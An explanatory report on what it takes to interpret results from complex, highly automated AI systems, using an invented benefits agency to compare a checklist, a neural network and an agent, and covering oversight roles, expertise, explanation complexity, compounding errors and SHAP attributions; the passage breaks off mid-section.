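# Complexity of highly automated AI systems and the expertise needed to interpret their results

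## What does it mean to interpret the results of a complex, highly automated AI system?

Interpreting the result of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means saying what its output means, how far to trust it and what people may do based on it. The output may be a number, a label, a paragraph of text or an action that the system has already taken. Someone has to interpret the output when hospitals use AI to look for bleeding in head scans, police forces use it to match faces, and welfare agencies use it to pick out claims for checking. Two properties of the system make interpretation harder. Complexity is how many parts, interactions and steps lie between input and output, and how hard they are for a person to follow. The level of automation is how much of the information gathering, analysis, decision-making and action the system carries out without a person.

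The word "interpret" has a narrower meaning in computer science, where model interpretability usually refers to methods for showing how a model arrives at its outputs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) argues that these methods are often designed without specifying who will use them, and so make most sense to the people who built them. A radiologist or a benefits officer needs to know more about a result than how the model produced it.

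### One score, four questions

Take an invented benefits agency that wants to find claims it may have overpaid. Its tool is a checklist that fits on a card:

score = 10 + 40A + 20B

A is 1 if the claimant has undeclared income and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the claimant has recently changed address and 0 otherwise. Only four results are possible:

- neither: 10 + 0 + 0 = 10
- undeclared income only: 10 + 40 + 0 = 50
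- recent move only: 10 + 0 + 20 = 30
- both: 10 + 40 + 20 = 70

Suppose a claim comes up with a score of 50. The officer who has to deal with it faces four separate tasks.

**Reading** the output means knowing that the 50 is a count of points on a scale with four possible values, not a 50 per cent chance of overpayment. To estimate that chance, the agency would have to check many claims that scored 50 and count how many it had overpaid.

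**Explaining** it means saying why this claim got this number. Here the explanation is complete: 10 points that every claim gets, plus 40 for undeclared income. (It does leave open why undeclared income costs 40 points rather than 25. For that the officer would have to ask whoever set the weights.)

**Verifying** a result means finding out whether it is right, which the formula cannot do. The claimant may have reported the income by letter and nobody typed it in, so A should have been 0. Or the income may be real but too small to change the award. In both cases the score is added up correctly, but the suspicion is unfounded. The score can also miss a real error. If the agency applied the wrong rate, the claim may score 10 and still contain a large overpayment, because neither A nor B depends on the rate.

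**Deciding** whether to act involves factors that don't belong in the score, such as what the law permits, how much money is at stake, whose mistake it was and whether the claimant can pay the rent next week. How much an officer should explain and verify first depends on the action. Opening the file for a second look does little harm, so an unexplained score may be reason enough, but stopping someone's income calls for more explanation and verification.

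People frequently confuse these four, most often by treating an explanation as a verification. Suresh and colleagues make a similar distinction among the things people want from interpretability. They list judging whether a prediction is reliable and understanding which factors influenced it as separate tasks, and working out how to use an output in later actions as an aim that may require several such tasks.

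### The same agency with a network, then an agent

The agency now replaces its card twice. The second version of the tool is a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of small calculations, with weights learned from past cases. It takes a few hundred fields from the claim record and produces one score. The third version is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps on its own to reach a goal. The agency's agent gathers records, writes a finding that the claimant received too much, and suspends payment.

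The network's score is about as easy to read, or misread, as the checklist's, but it is much harder to explain because no short list of points adds up to it. Reading the agent's result is different because it has several parts (the records, the written finding and the suspension), and each can be right or wrong separately. For example, a finding can follow soundly from the wrong person's records, and a real overpayment can lead to a suspension that the law does not allow.

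To say how much each version does without a person, the usual starting point is Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and they divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The three versions of the agency's tool compare like this:

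| Stage | Checklist | Neural network | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Officer fills in A and B | System reads fields from the claim record | Agent searches for and fetches records |
| Analysing it | Formula adds the points | Network computes a score | Agent combines the records and writes a finding |
| Deciding | Officer | Officer, with the score on screen | Agent selects suspension |
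| Acting | Officer | Officer | Agent suspends payment |

Parasuraman and colleagues give a ten-point scale for the deciding stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The agency could run its agent at level 5 or level 7 without changing the model. At level 5 an officer interprets the finding while the claimant is still being paid, whereas at level 7 the officer interprets it after the claimant has lost the money and decides whether to give it back.

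*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, combines stage and level into one quantity called the degree of automation. The degree rises when automation reaches a later stage or a higher level within a stage. The agent has a higher degree of automation than the network because it reaches both a later stage and a higher level.

### Simple systems that act, complex systems that advise

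The agent is both complex and highly automated, but these properties vary separately. The agency could connect its three-term checklist to the payment system, fill in A and B from a data match, and suspend overnight every claim that scores 70. That would be a trivial calculation with very high automation. It could also show the network's score on the officer's screen and change nothing else, which would be a complex calculation with little automation. The Council on Criminal Justice's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), produced by the research organisation RAND, also separates the two. It gives each tool for policing, courts or prisons one code for automation (fully automated, human review required, or decision support only) and another for transparency (explainable, partially explainable, or black box).

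In Australia, a computer system applied a simple rule with too little human involvement. The Targeted Compliance Framework requires job seekers to complete set activities to receive income support, and officials once had to cut or cancel payments when someone persistently failed to do so. A 2022 law change gave officials more discretion, but iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the "predominantly automated" system to match. Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* reports that the payments of 964 people ended automatically between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that cancellations under the relevant section of the Act were not lawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income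 Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*.

Anybody could state the rule in that case. An official could have read each result correctly, explained it in a sentence and confirmed that the person had missed the activities, and the cancellation would still have been unlawful because nobody had weighed the person's circumstances. The failure was entirely in how the decisions were made, and it does not follow that all 964 people would have kept their payments under a proper process. The employment department seems to allow for this in its compensation plan. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists, among the things to consider, whether the person no longer needed income support.

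In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe security staff who use an opaque object-identification model to flag possible threats. The model flags an unarmed man, but a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. Wood and Rebera then put the same model inside a weapon that can engage targets by itself. The model is equally opaque and makes the same error, but no person has a chance to catch it. They conclude that opacity and autonomy compound each other's risks. The harmless outcome in the first case depends on the guard checking the video, and people tend to accept automated advice without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

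### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system. The checklist is clear to the officer who has the card but opaque to a claimant who receives a letter with the number 70 on it.

Secrecy is one of three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described in 2016, in an account that Wood and Rebera build on. The agency may keep its weights secret so that claimants cannot arrange their affairs around them. The provider (the body that builds or sells a system) may also refuse, on grounds of trade secrecy, to show the deployer (the body that uses it) how its network works. Training staff does not solve this problem, because even an officer with a doctorate in statistics cannot read weights that nobody will show her. The remedy is disclosure, through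 a contract or a law.

Another source of difficulty is a lack of technical literacy, which, unlike the others, training can fix. An officer can learn in an afternoon that a score is not a probability. People also learn to read a network's code and test reports, though that takes much longer.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale of machine-learning models and the way they work. Wood and Rebera point out that a person competent to understand such a model in principle may still be unable to in practice, because it has too many weights and connections for anyone to examine. Retraining makes this harder, since a new version may replace the old one within weeks, before anybody has finished reviewing it. Wood and Rebera also call nearly all models that learn from large datasets opaque in principle, meaning that no human is in a position to understand core aspects of them. Some of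 their grounds don't support so strong a claim. For example, they cite mathematics that nobody knows yet, but someone could discover it later. The practical limit is still decisive for the agency, because no course will enable an officer to trace the network's score for one claim through all its calculations in a morning.

A course can teach the officer how the network behaves. She can learn that it scores self-employed claimants badly even if she cannot follow any single score from start to finish. Wood and Rebera rely heavily on this sort of knowledge, arguing that people of developed judgment and character can use opaque systems responsibly if they also have a minimal sufficient knowledge of what the systems do. Their argument is philosophical and set mostly in the military, and the hard part is still deciding how much knowledge is sufficient.

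### Who needs to understand what

Early attempts to sort people by their needs used either expertise (novice, expert) or role. Suresh and colleagues discuss a role scheme by Tomsett and others that includes a model's creators, operators, executors and examiners, the people it makes decisions about, and the people whose data went into it. Suresh and colleagues object that such labels mix up what people know with what they want. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need quite different explanations of it. An auditor may want the same detail about individual inputs as a developer but know much less about machine learning. It is safer to start from what each person has to do.

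The user at the agency is the officer handling a single claim. She needs to know what the score means, how reliable it is for similar claims, which facts to check, and what the rules let her do next. She also has to justify the outcome to the claimant.

An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor the system and who can reject, reverse or stop what it does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They stress that user and overseer are roles, and that one person may hold both. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient holds both roles, and Gaube and colleagues call this correction real-time oversight. They also describe systemic oversight, in which a developer, for example, monitors results in bulk and retrains the model,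 and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The benefits officer cannot do systemic oversight from her desk, because no single claim will show that the share of high-scoring claims that turn out to be sound is rising from month to month.

On their account, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available, and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Suppose the agent relied on a tax record from the wrong year. If the officer sees only the written finding, the information is not available to her. If the date is on page 14 of a log, it is available, but she will probably miss it. She may also see the date without knowing that the rules call for the current year. More training would help with this last problem, but fixing the first would require a screen that shows her the date.

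Auditors usually check the system later, against a standard. They need records of which version of the model scored which claims, on what data and after what tests. They can do much of their work without judging any particular claimant.

The people affected by a decision need to know the least about how the system works. A claimant needs to know that the agency has the wrong income figure for March and how to get it changed, but she doesn't need to know the network's weights. She also knows things nobody inside the agency does. Suresh and colleagues count this lived, personal knowledge as a form of expertise, and they note that lawyers and activists, as well as the person concerned, may want to contest a decision.

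### Two kinds of expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject that the output is about, such as radiology or benefits law. System expertise is knowledge of how the particular AI system works, was tested and tends to fail. The agency needs both. Suppose the law requires it to ignore certain small payments when it calculates an award. The benefits lawyer knows this, and the analyst who maintains the checklist knows that A becomes 1 whenever the tax records show any payment missing from the claim. The agency has to combine these two facts to see that it is adding 40 points to the scores of people who have done nothing wrong.

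General knowledge of machine learning is not expertise in a particular system. An engineer who has never seen the agency's test results does not know where its network fails, while an officer who has used it for three years may have a fair idea without knowing the mathematics. Suresh and colleagues allow for this by dividing knowledge into formal (theory, from study), instrumental (the use of tools, from practice) and personal (experience). They also distinguish whether each kind concerns machine learning, the data domain or the wider setting, which they call the milieu. Knowledge of the milieu is easy to overlook. For example, the checklist adds 20 points for a recent move, and someone who knows the local housing market may realise that poor tenants move often because their leases are short, which they would not learn from a statute book or a test report.

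The kinds also overlap. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for a primer on AI. Yet because they had worked with other clinical technology, these practitioners already expected a model's output to be imperfect and could propose test cases for it.

One person seldom has all the expertise needed to interpret such a system's results. When Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight on cases in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, they found that filling it in properly took people who work with the system on the task, people with technical knowledge, and people who know AI governance and ethics. But dividing the work can create problems. In the hiring case, which had two overseers, writing down their roles revealed the risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

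## Why do layered networks and automation make a result hard to trace?

However the agency divides the work of interpretation, someone will eventually ask where a particular score came from. One line of addition is enough to explain a checklist score, but explaining a network's score takes much more. The reason is visible even in a network small enough to work out on paper.

### A network with two inputs

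Each layer of a neural network consists of simple units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the score.

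Suppose the agency trains a tiny network on the same two inputs as its checklist, A for undeclared income and B for a recent move, and ends up with this:

score = 10 + 20·max(0, A) + 40·max(0, A + B − 1)

The network has one hidden layer, a layer between the inputs and the output, with two units. The income unit, max(0, A), is 1 whenever there is undeclared income. The joint unit, max(0, A + B − 1), is 1 only when both facts are true.

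| Claim | Income unit | Joint unit | Network's score | Checklist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Undeclared income only (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 50 |
| Recent move only (A = 0, B = 1) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Both (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 | 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 | 70 |

The two models agree when both facts are true or neither is, and disagree when only one is. Someone who compared them only on claims that scored 70 would conclude that nothing had changed.

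The checklist adds 40 points for undeclared income whatever else is true of the claimant, while the network adds 20 if she has not moved recently and 60 if she has. A recent move adds nothing by itself but adds 40 points alongside undeclared income, which statisticians call an interaction. An officer can't get a single figure for the move from the formula, because its effect depends on the rest of the claim.

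The ReLU creates the interaction. If the units passed their totals on unchanged, the score would be 10 + 20A + 40(A + B − 1), which simplifies to −30 + 60A + 40B, another checklist with different points. Adding more layers of the same kind wouldn't create an interaction either, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

### A network with 10,689 parameters

Now give the network 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each, and one output. This is still smaller than the agency's real network, which takes a few hundred fields. Its parameters (weights and biases) are:

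- first hidden layer: 100 × 64 weights + 64 biases = 6,464
- second hidden layer: 64 × 64 weights + 64 biases = 4,160
- output: 64 weights + 1 bias = 65

The network has 10,689 parameters. To reproduce one score by hand, an officer would need up to 10,560 multiplications, which would take about 29 hours at ten seconds each. At the end she would have 128 intermediate numbers with no labels.

The result for a single claim is easier to trace, because once the units at zero are identified, the rest of the network reduces to an ordinary weighted sum of the 100 inputs, and a computer can print the weights at once. But the next claim may switch some units on and others off, which changes the weights, so an explanation that is right for one claimant may be wrong for the next.

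Testing a network on every possible case soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Twenty yes/no inputs give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, which a computer can score quickly but nobody can read. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer scoring a billion cases a second some 40 trillion years. A network can also be hard to summarize, because the effect of an input can differ from case to case. A checklist with twenty yes/no items has as many cases as a network with twenty such inputs, but its points simply add, so 21 numbers (twenty point values and a starting score) determine every result. For a network, no such short list may exist.

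It is also hard to say what the hidden units in large models stand for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, researchers described in 1986 how a network can spread a concept across several units. This is usually called distributed representation. For example, the agency's records might have no field for seasonal work, yet the network could respond to seasonal workers through a pattern across thirty units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. An officer who looked up one of those units might find it active for seasonal workers, students and people with two landlords.

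Some units are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who inspected language networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. By mid-2024, others were extracting recognisable features from models with billions of parameters. Even so, Barez and colleagues write that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

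### Can complexity be measured?

The number of parameters is easy to count but is a poor measure of how hard a result is to trace. The tiny network has more parts than the checklist, but anyone can follow it, while most people could not follow a checklist with 5,000 items.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed more useful distinctions. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. (Lipton also names algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training method: for a linear model one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, and for deep networks one generally can't.)

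The tiny network passes both tests, since a person can compute it mentally and the joint unit means "both facts are true". The 10,689-parameter network takes about 29 hours longer to compute than the first test allows, and it probably fails the second test as well. But Lipton denies that any family of models is interpretable by nature. A deep decision tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact network. A decision tree may also have thousands of branches but need only ten questions to classify any one claim, so an officer could easily trace a single result without knowing what the whole tree does.

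Even in a decomposable model, such as a linear one, the weights can mislead because they seem to describe the world directly but depend on which other inputs are present. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Elderly people get vaccinated more often and are at greater risk, so a model without age attributes some of their risk to the vaccine.

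There is no agreed way to measure simulatability or decomposability, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for testing either. Earlier researchers had asked people to estimate a linear model's output and recorded how far off they were. The 2020 study instead asked multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and tested decomposability by asking how the formula would behave as one variable moved through a range. Scores on such tests depend on who takes them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept, addresses simulatability by limiting the depth of its decision trees. This is practical, but it doesn't test whether a person can follow the model.

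### How hard are explanations to compute?

Computer scientists have a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on people at all, namely how fast the work of answering a question grows as the model gets bigger. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied it to explanations. They studied models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, written M: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}, and asked four questions about a given input x:

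- **Minimum change.** Can one reverse the decision by changing at most k inputs? In symbols, is there a y with d(x, y) ≤ k and M(y) ≠ M(x), where d counts the inputs that differ?
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** Is there a set of at most k inputs whose values settle the decision, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Checking a reason.** Is a proposed set of inputs really sufficient in this sense?
- **Counting.** If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others lead to a yes?

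The agency's tools fit this setting if it flags every claim that scores 50 or more. A claimant with undeclared income and a recent move scores 70 on both tools. On the checklist, undeclared income alone is a sufficient reason for the flag, because the score is 50 without the move and 70 with it. On the tiny network, the smallest sufficient reason contains both facts. So if the claimant proves that she never moved, her claim keeps its flag on the checklist but loses it on the network.

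With two inputs, anyone can find these answers by listing four cases. Barceló and colleagues asked whether any method is fundamentally faster than that kind of search for larger models. They compared perceptrons, which are networks with no hidden layer (the checklist with its threshold is one), multilayer networks with ReLU units, and free binary decision diagrams. These diagrams are flow charts of yes/no questions that never repeat a question on one route, and they include decision trees as a special case.

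| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows like, for example, n² or n³ rather than doubling with each extra input. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems thought to stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly, and #P covers counting solutions.

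Barceló and colleagues then call a class of models C₁ strictly more interpretable than C₂ for a question Q if Q(C₁) lies in a complexity class K₁, Q(C₂) is hard for a class K₂, and K₁ is strictly contained in K₂. Under the standard assumptions that such classes differ, decision diagrams are more interpretable than multilayer networks on all four questions, and perceptrons are more interpretable than networks on all but counting. A fast method can still approximate the count for perceptrons but not for networks. Neither diagrams nor perceptrons are more interpretable overall. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, the usual example of a readable model.

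In the proofs, the difference comes from whether inputs interact. In a perceptron the inputs add up without interacting, so one can rank them by how strongly each supports the current decision and change the strongest first. In a network, ReLU units can imitate logic gates. The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x + y − 1), which is the agency's joint unit, computes "x and y". Enough of these units can encode any logical formula, so a question about the network's decision may be as hard to answer as a very difficult logic puzzle.

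The effect of depth is less clear. The questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so ordinary complexity classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Using a finer theory, Barceló and colleagues found a separation for the minimum-change question: for every t ≥ 1, networks with 3t + 3 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers. For t = 1, this compares 6 layers with 36. The result assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes is strict and that the weights have limited precision.

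People also ask "even if" questions, such as whether the agency would still have flagged the claim even if the claimant had not moved. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports the same pattern for these questions: they are easier to answer for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for multilayer networks.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied circuits inside the network in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, and a sufficient circuit reproduces some behaviour of the full network by itself. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete if it has to work for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for all inputs. Unlike with the minimum-change question, limiting the network's depth did not make this problem easier. They also ruled out five standard kinds of approximate answer for the hard versions.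 For the older question about sufficient reasons, they proved that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer.

Researchers sometimes find a small circuit that matches the network on their test cases but fails on others. Adolfi and colleagues attribute these "interpretability illusions" partly to the gap between one input and all inputs. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the circuit that a search returns may also depend heavily on the performance metric and cut-off that the researchers choose.

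These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every network of a given type, including networks built to encode a puzzle, but leave open whether the networks agencies train are easier. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues consider whether trained networks have internal structure that helps, and judge that the evidence so far is against it. They also find easier questions that are still worth asking. For example, a fast method can return a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it, as long as the circuit's other neurons don't all have to be essential.

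The results also describe how the computation grows with the size of the network, so a laptop can still try all 1,048,576 cases of a twenty-input network. They don't measure how hard a network is for a person to understand. Three of the four questions are classed as easy for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, yet no officer could keep it in her head. A correct answer can also be useless to her, for example if the smallest change that would clear a claimant is being 20 years older.

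### What automation adds

The agency's agent chains several models together. It might use one model to turn scanned letters into text, query the tax database, get a score from the network, have a language model write the finding, and then instruct the payment system to suspend payments. Suppose the scan is blurred and the first model reads a monthly income of 340 as 840. It passes on 840 with no sign that the scan was poor. Even if every later step works correctly, the agent will still produce a wrong finding, which may be well written.

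If each of n independent steps is right with probability p, the probability that all of them are right is pⁿ. For twenty steps that are each right 99 per cent of the time, this is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so about 18 findings in 100 contain at least one wrong step. Nothing in the final output shows whether a step failed or which one it was. With a hundred such steps, all of them are right only about 37 per cent of the time. For all twenty steps to be right 99 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

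The steps in a real run aren't independent. If the agent fetches the wrong person's records, most of the later steps will be wrong too, so errors are concentrated in some runs and more of the others are error-free than the formula predicts. A wrong step can also do no harm, such as misreading a letter that the agent never uses, and an agent may notice and correct its own mistake. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Agents released since then can take on longer jobs, which have more steps that can go wrong, even if each step has become more reliable.

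Errors accumulate across inputs in the same way, with no AI agent involved. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. If the staff who enter them make a typing error 1 per cent of the time, Rudin calculates, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one. (With 130 independent entries the figure is about 73 per cent. With three entries it would be 3 per cent.)

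Some automated systems also give different results on different runs. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) distinguishes automation, which follows fixed rules to a predetermined outcome, from the autonomy of AI systems that derive their decisions from data. The checklist gives the same score for the same claim every time, and so does the trained network unless someone retrains it. A language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same agent can take different steps on the same claim from one run to the next. The tax records may also have changed between runs. An auditor who reruns the case and gets a different finding doesn't know whether the first finding was a fluke, the second was, or the data changed.

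Repeated runs can still be useful. If the agent suspends payment in seven runs out of ten and asks for more documents in the other three, the claimant lost her income partly by chance, and an officer would want to know that before defending the decision. But repeated runs only show how the agent tends to handle the claim. To find out what happened in the run that stopped her payments, the agency needs a record of the model version that run used, the data at the time and each intermediate result.

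### Does accuracy require opacity?

People usually accept an opaque model because they think it predicts better. Rudin argues that this advantage is often a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful fields, such as age, income or number of previous convictions. She finds little difference between complicated and simple models on such data once analysts have prepared it properly. Her best-known evidence is a model that the CORELS learning algorithm produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its true and false positive rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS.

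COMPAS is a slightly awkward comparison because Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that 130 factors and secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but this is weaker evidence about neural networks. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. The algorithms there differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

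Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work. CORELS looks for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the amount of accuracy the analyst would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. This search is itself computationally hard in the worst case, although CORELS finished the Broward problem in under a minute. An interpretable model thus moves some of the difficult computation from the explaining of results to the building of the model. It also takes analysts with domain knowledge, whom many organisations don't have, and it gives companies less to sell.

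There are good objections to extending her argument further. She reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience is mainly with tables of data. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some interpretability into those models too. Language looks harder still. Barez and colleagues cover methods for training networks with sparser weights or features so that people can read them more easily, but they say the gap in understanding today's large models may widen. Lipton's point about inputs also applies. For five rules to match a network, an analyst may have to invent inputs such as "ratio of declared to expected income, smoothed over six months", which make even a short list of rules hard to understand.

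Much depends on how accuracy is measured. Across 100,000 claims, a model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more mistakes. The agency could accept that loss if its officers, able to read the simpler model, caught more than 1,000 errors that would otherwise have got through. Comparing models on past data cannot settle whether they would, because it does not measure what officers do.

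A model can also fit past data well and still be the wrong one to use. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. The agency has a similar problem if its overpayment records come only from claims that officers chose to investigate, because a network that fits those records accurately may have learned whom officers tend to suspect.

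Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The agency could easily do this for its scoring network by training a short rule list on the same claims. It can't do the same for the agent, because a rule list can't read letters. It could, however, have the agent gather the records and use the checklist to score the claim. Officers would still have to check whether the agent had read the letters correctly, but they could see exactly why the claim scored 50.

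## What do explanation tools show, and what must a reader know to use them?

If the agency keeps its neural network, it can add an explanation tool, a method that produces an account of why a model gave an output, usually after the fact. The officer might then see a bar chart beside each score, whose longest bars mark the inputs that raised the score most. The chart is far easier to read than 10,689 parameters, but its meaning depends on choices that don't appear on her screen.

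### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs as amounts of credit. One popular method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are points on the score. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

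where n is the number of inputs and S stands in turn for every set of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and the rest have values from a baseline, a reference case that somebody chose when setting up the tool. The right-hand bracket is the number of points that i adds when it joins S, and the left-hand bracket is a weight. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when i arrives, and takes the average.

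Take the agency's two-input network again:

score = 10 + 20·max(0, A) + 40·max(0, A + B − 1)

A claimant with undeclared income and a recent move (A = B = 1) scores 70. Let the baseline be a claimant with neither, who scores 10. There are two possible orders:

- If income arrives first, the score goes from 10 to 30 and then to 70, so A adds 20 and B adds 40.
- If the move arrives first, the score stays at 10 and then goes to 70, so B adds 0 and A adds 60.

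The credit for A is (20 + 60)/2 = 40, and the credit for B is (40 + 0)/2 = 20. They add up to 60 points, the difference between 10 and 70.

On the checklist, undeclared income adds 40 points and a recent move adds 20 in either order, so the credits are also 40 and 20. An officer who sees "undeclared income +40, recent move +20" can't tell which model produced the chart. But a claimant who has moved and has no undeclared income scores 30 on the checklist and 10 on the network. If the officer concludes that the agency adds 20 points for every recent move, she is right if it uses the checklist but wrong if it uses the network.

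The interaction causes this because the Shapley formula splits the joint unit's 40 points equally, 20 to each input. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an input is weak by itself but decisive in combination with others, and derives other ways to divide the shared part. Any division still gives one number per input, so a reader who doesn't know that the inputs interact won't learn it from the credits.

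The baseline matters too. Suppose the tool compares the claimant with the average claim instead, and half of all claims have undeclared income and half, independently, have a recent move. The average score is then 30 on the network and 40 on the checklist, which leaves fewer points to divide:

| What the officer asks | Network: A, B | Checklist: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, compared with a claimant who has neither fact | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
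| Credit, compared with the average claim | 25, 15 | 20, 10 |
| Fall in the score if that fact alone turns out to be false | 60, 40 | 40, 20 |

The last row matters most to a claimant. If she proves she never moved, her network score falls by 40 points, twice the 20 points shown for the move on the chart. These numbers describe only how the model uses its inputs, not whether moving house causes overpayments.

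Even that description depends on how the tool fills in the inputs outside S. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common choices. The interventional version draws the missing values from all claims, while the observational version draws them only from claims that match the known values. Suppose a model computes 10 + 40A and ignores C, which records whether the tax office has written a note. A and C are both 1 in half of all claims and both 0 in the rest. A claim where both are 1 scores 50, against an average of 30. The interventional version gives all 20 points to A. The observational version gives 10 to A and 10 to C, because the presence of a note is enough to predict the undeclared income. A claimant who saw that chart might waste weeks disputing a note that the model never used.

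The formula is popular for good reasons. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that, for a given choice of v and baseline, Shapley values are the only additive credits with three properties: they sum to the gap between output and baseline, they give nothing to a missing input, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But calculating them exactly requires averaging over all 2ⁿ sets of inputs, so for a network with a few hundred fields the tool has to estimate them, and the officer's chart may also contain sampling error.

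### How data scientists read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted income from US census records. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can plot and inspect each curve directly.

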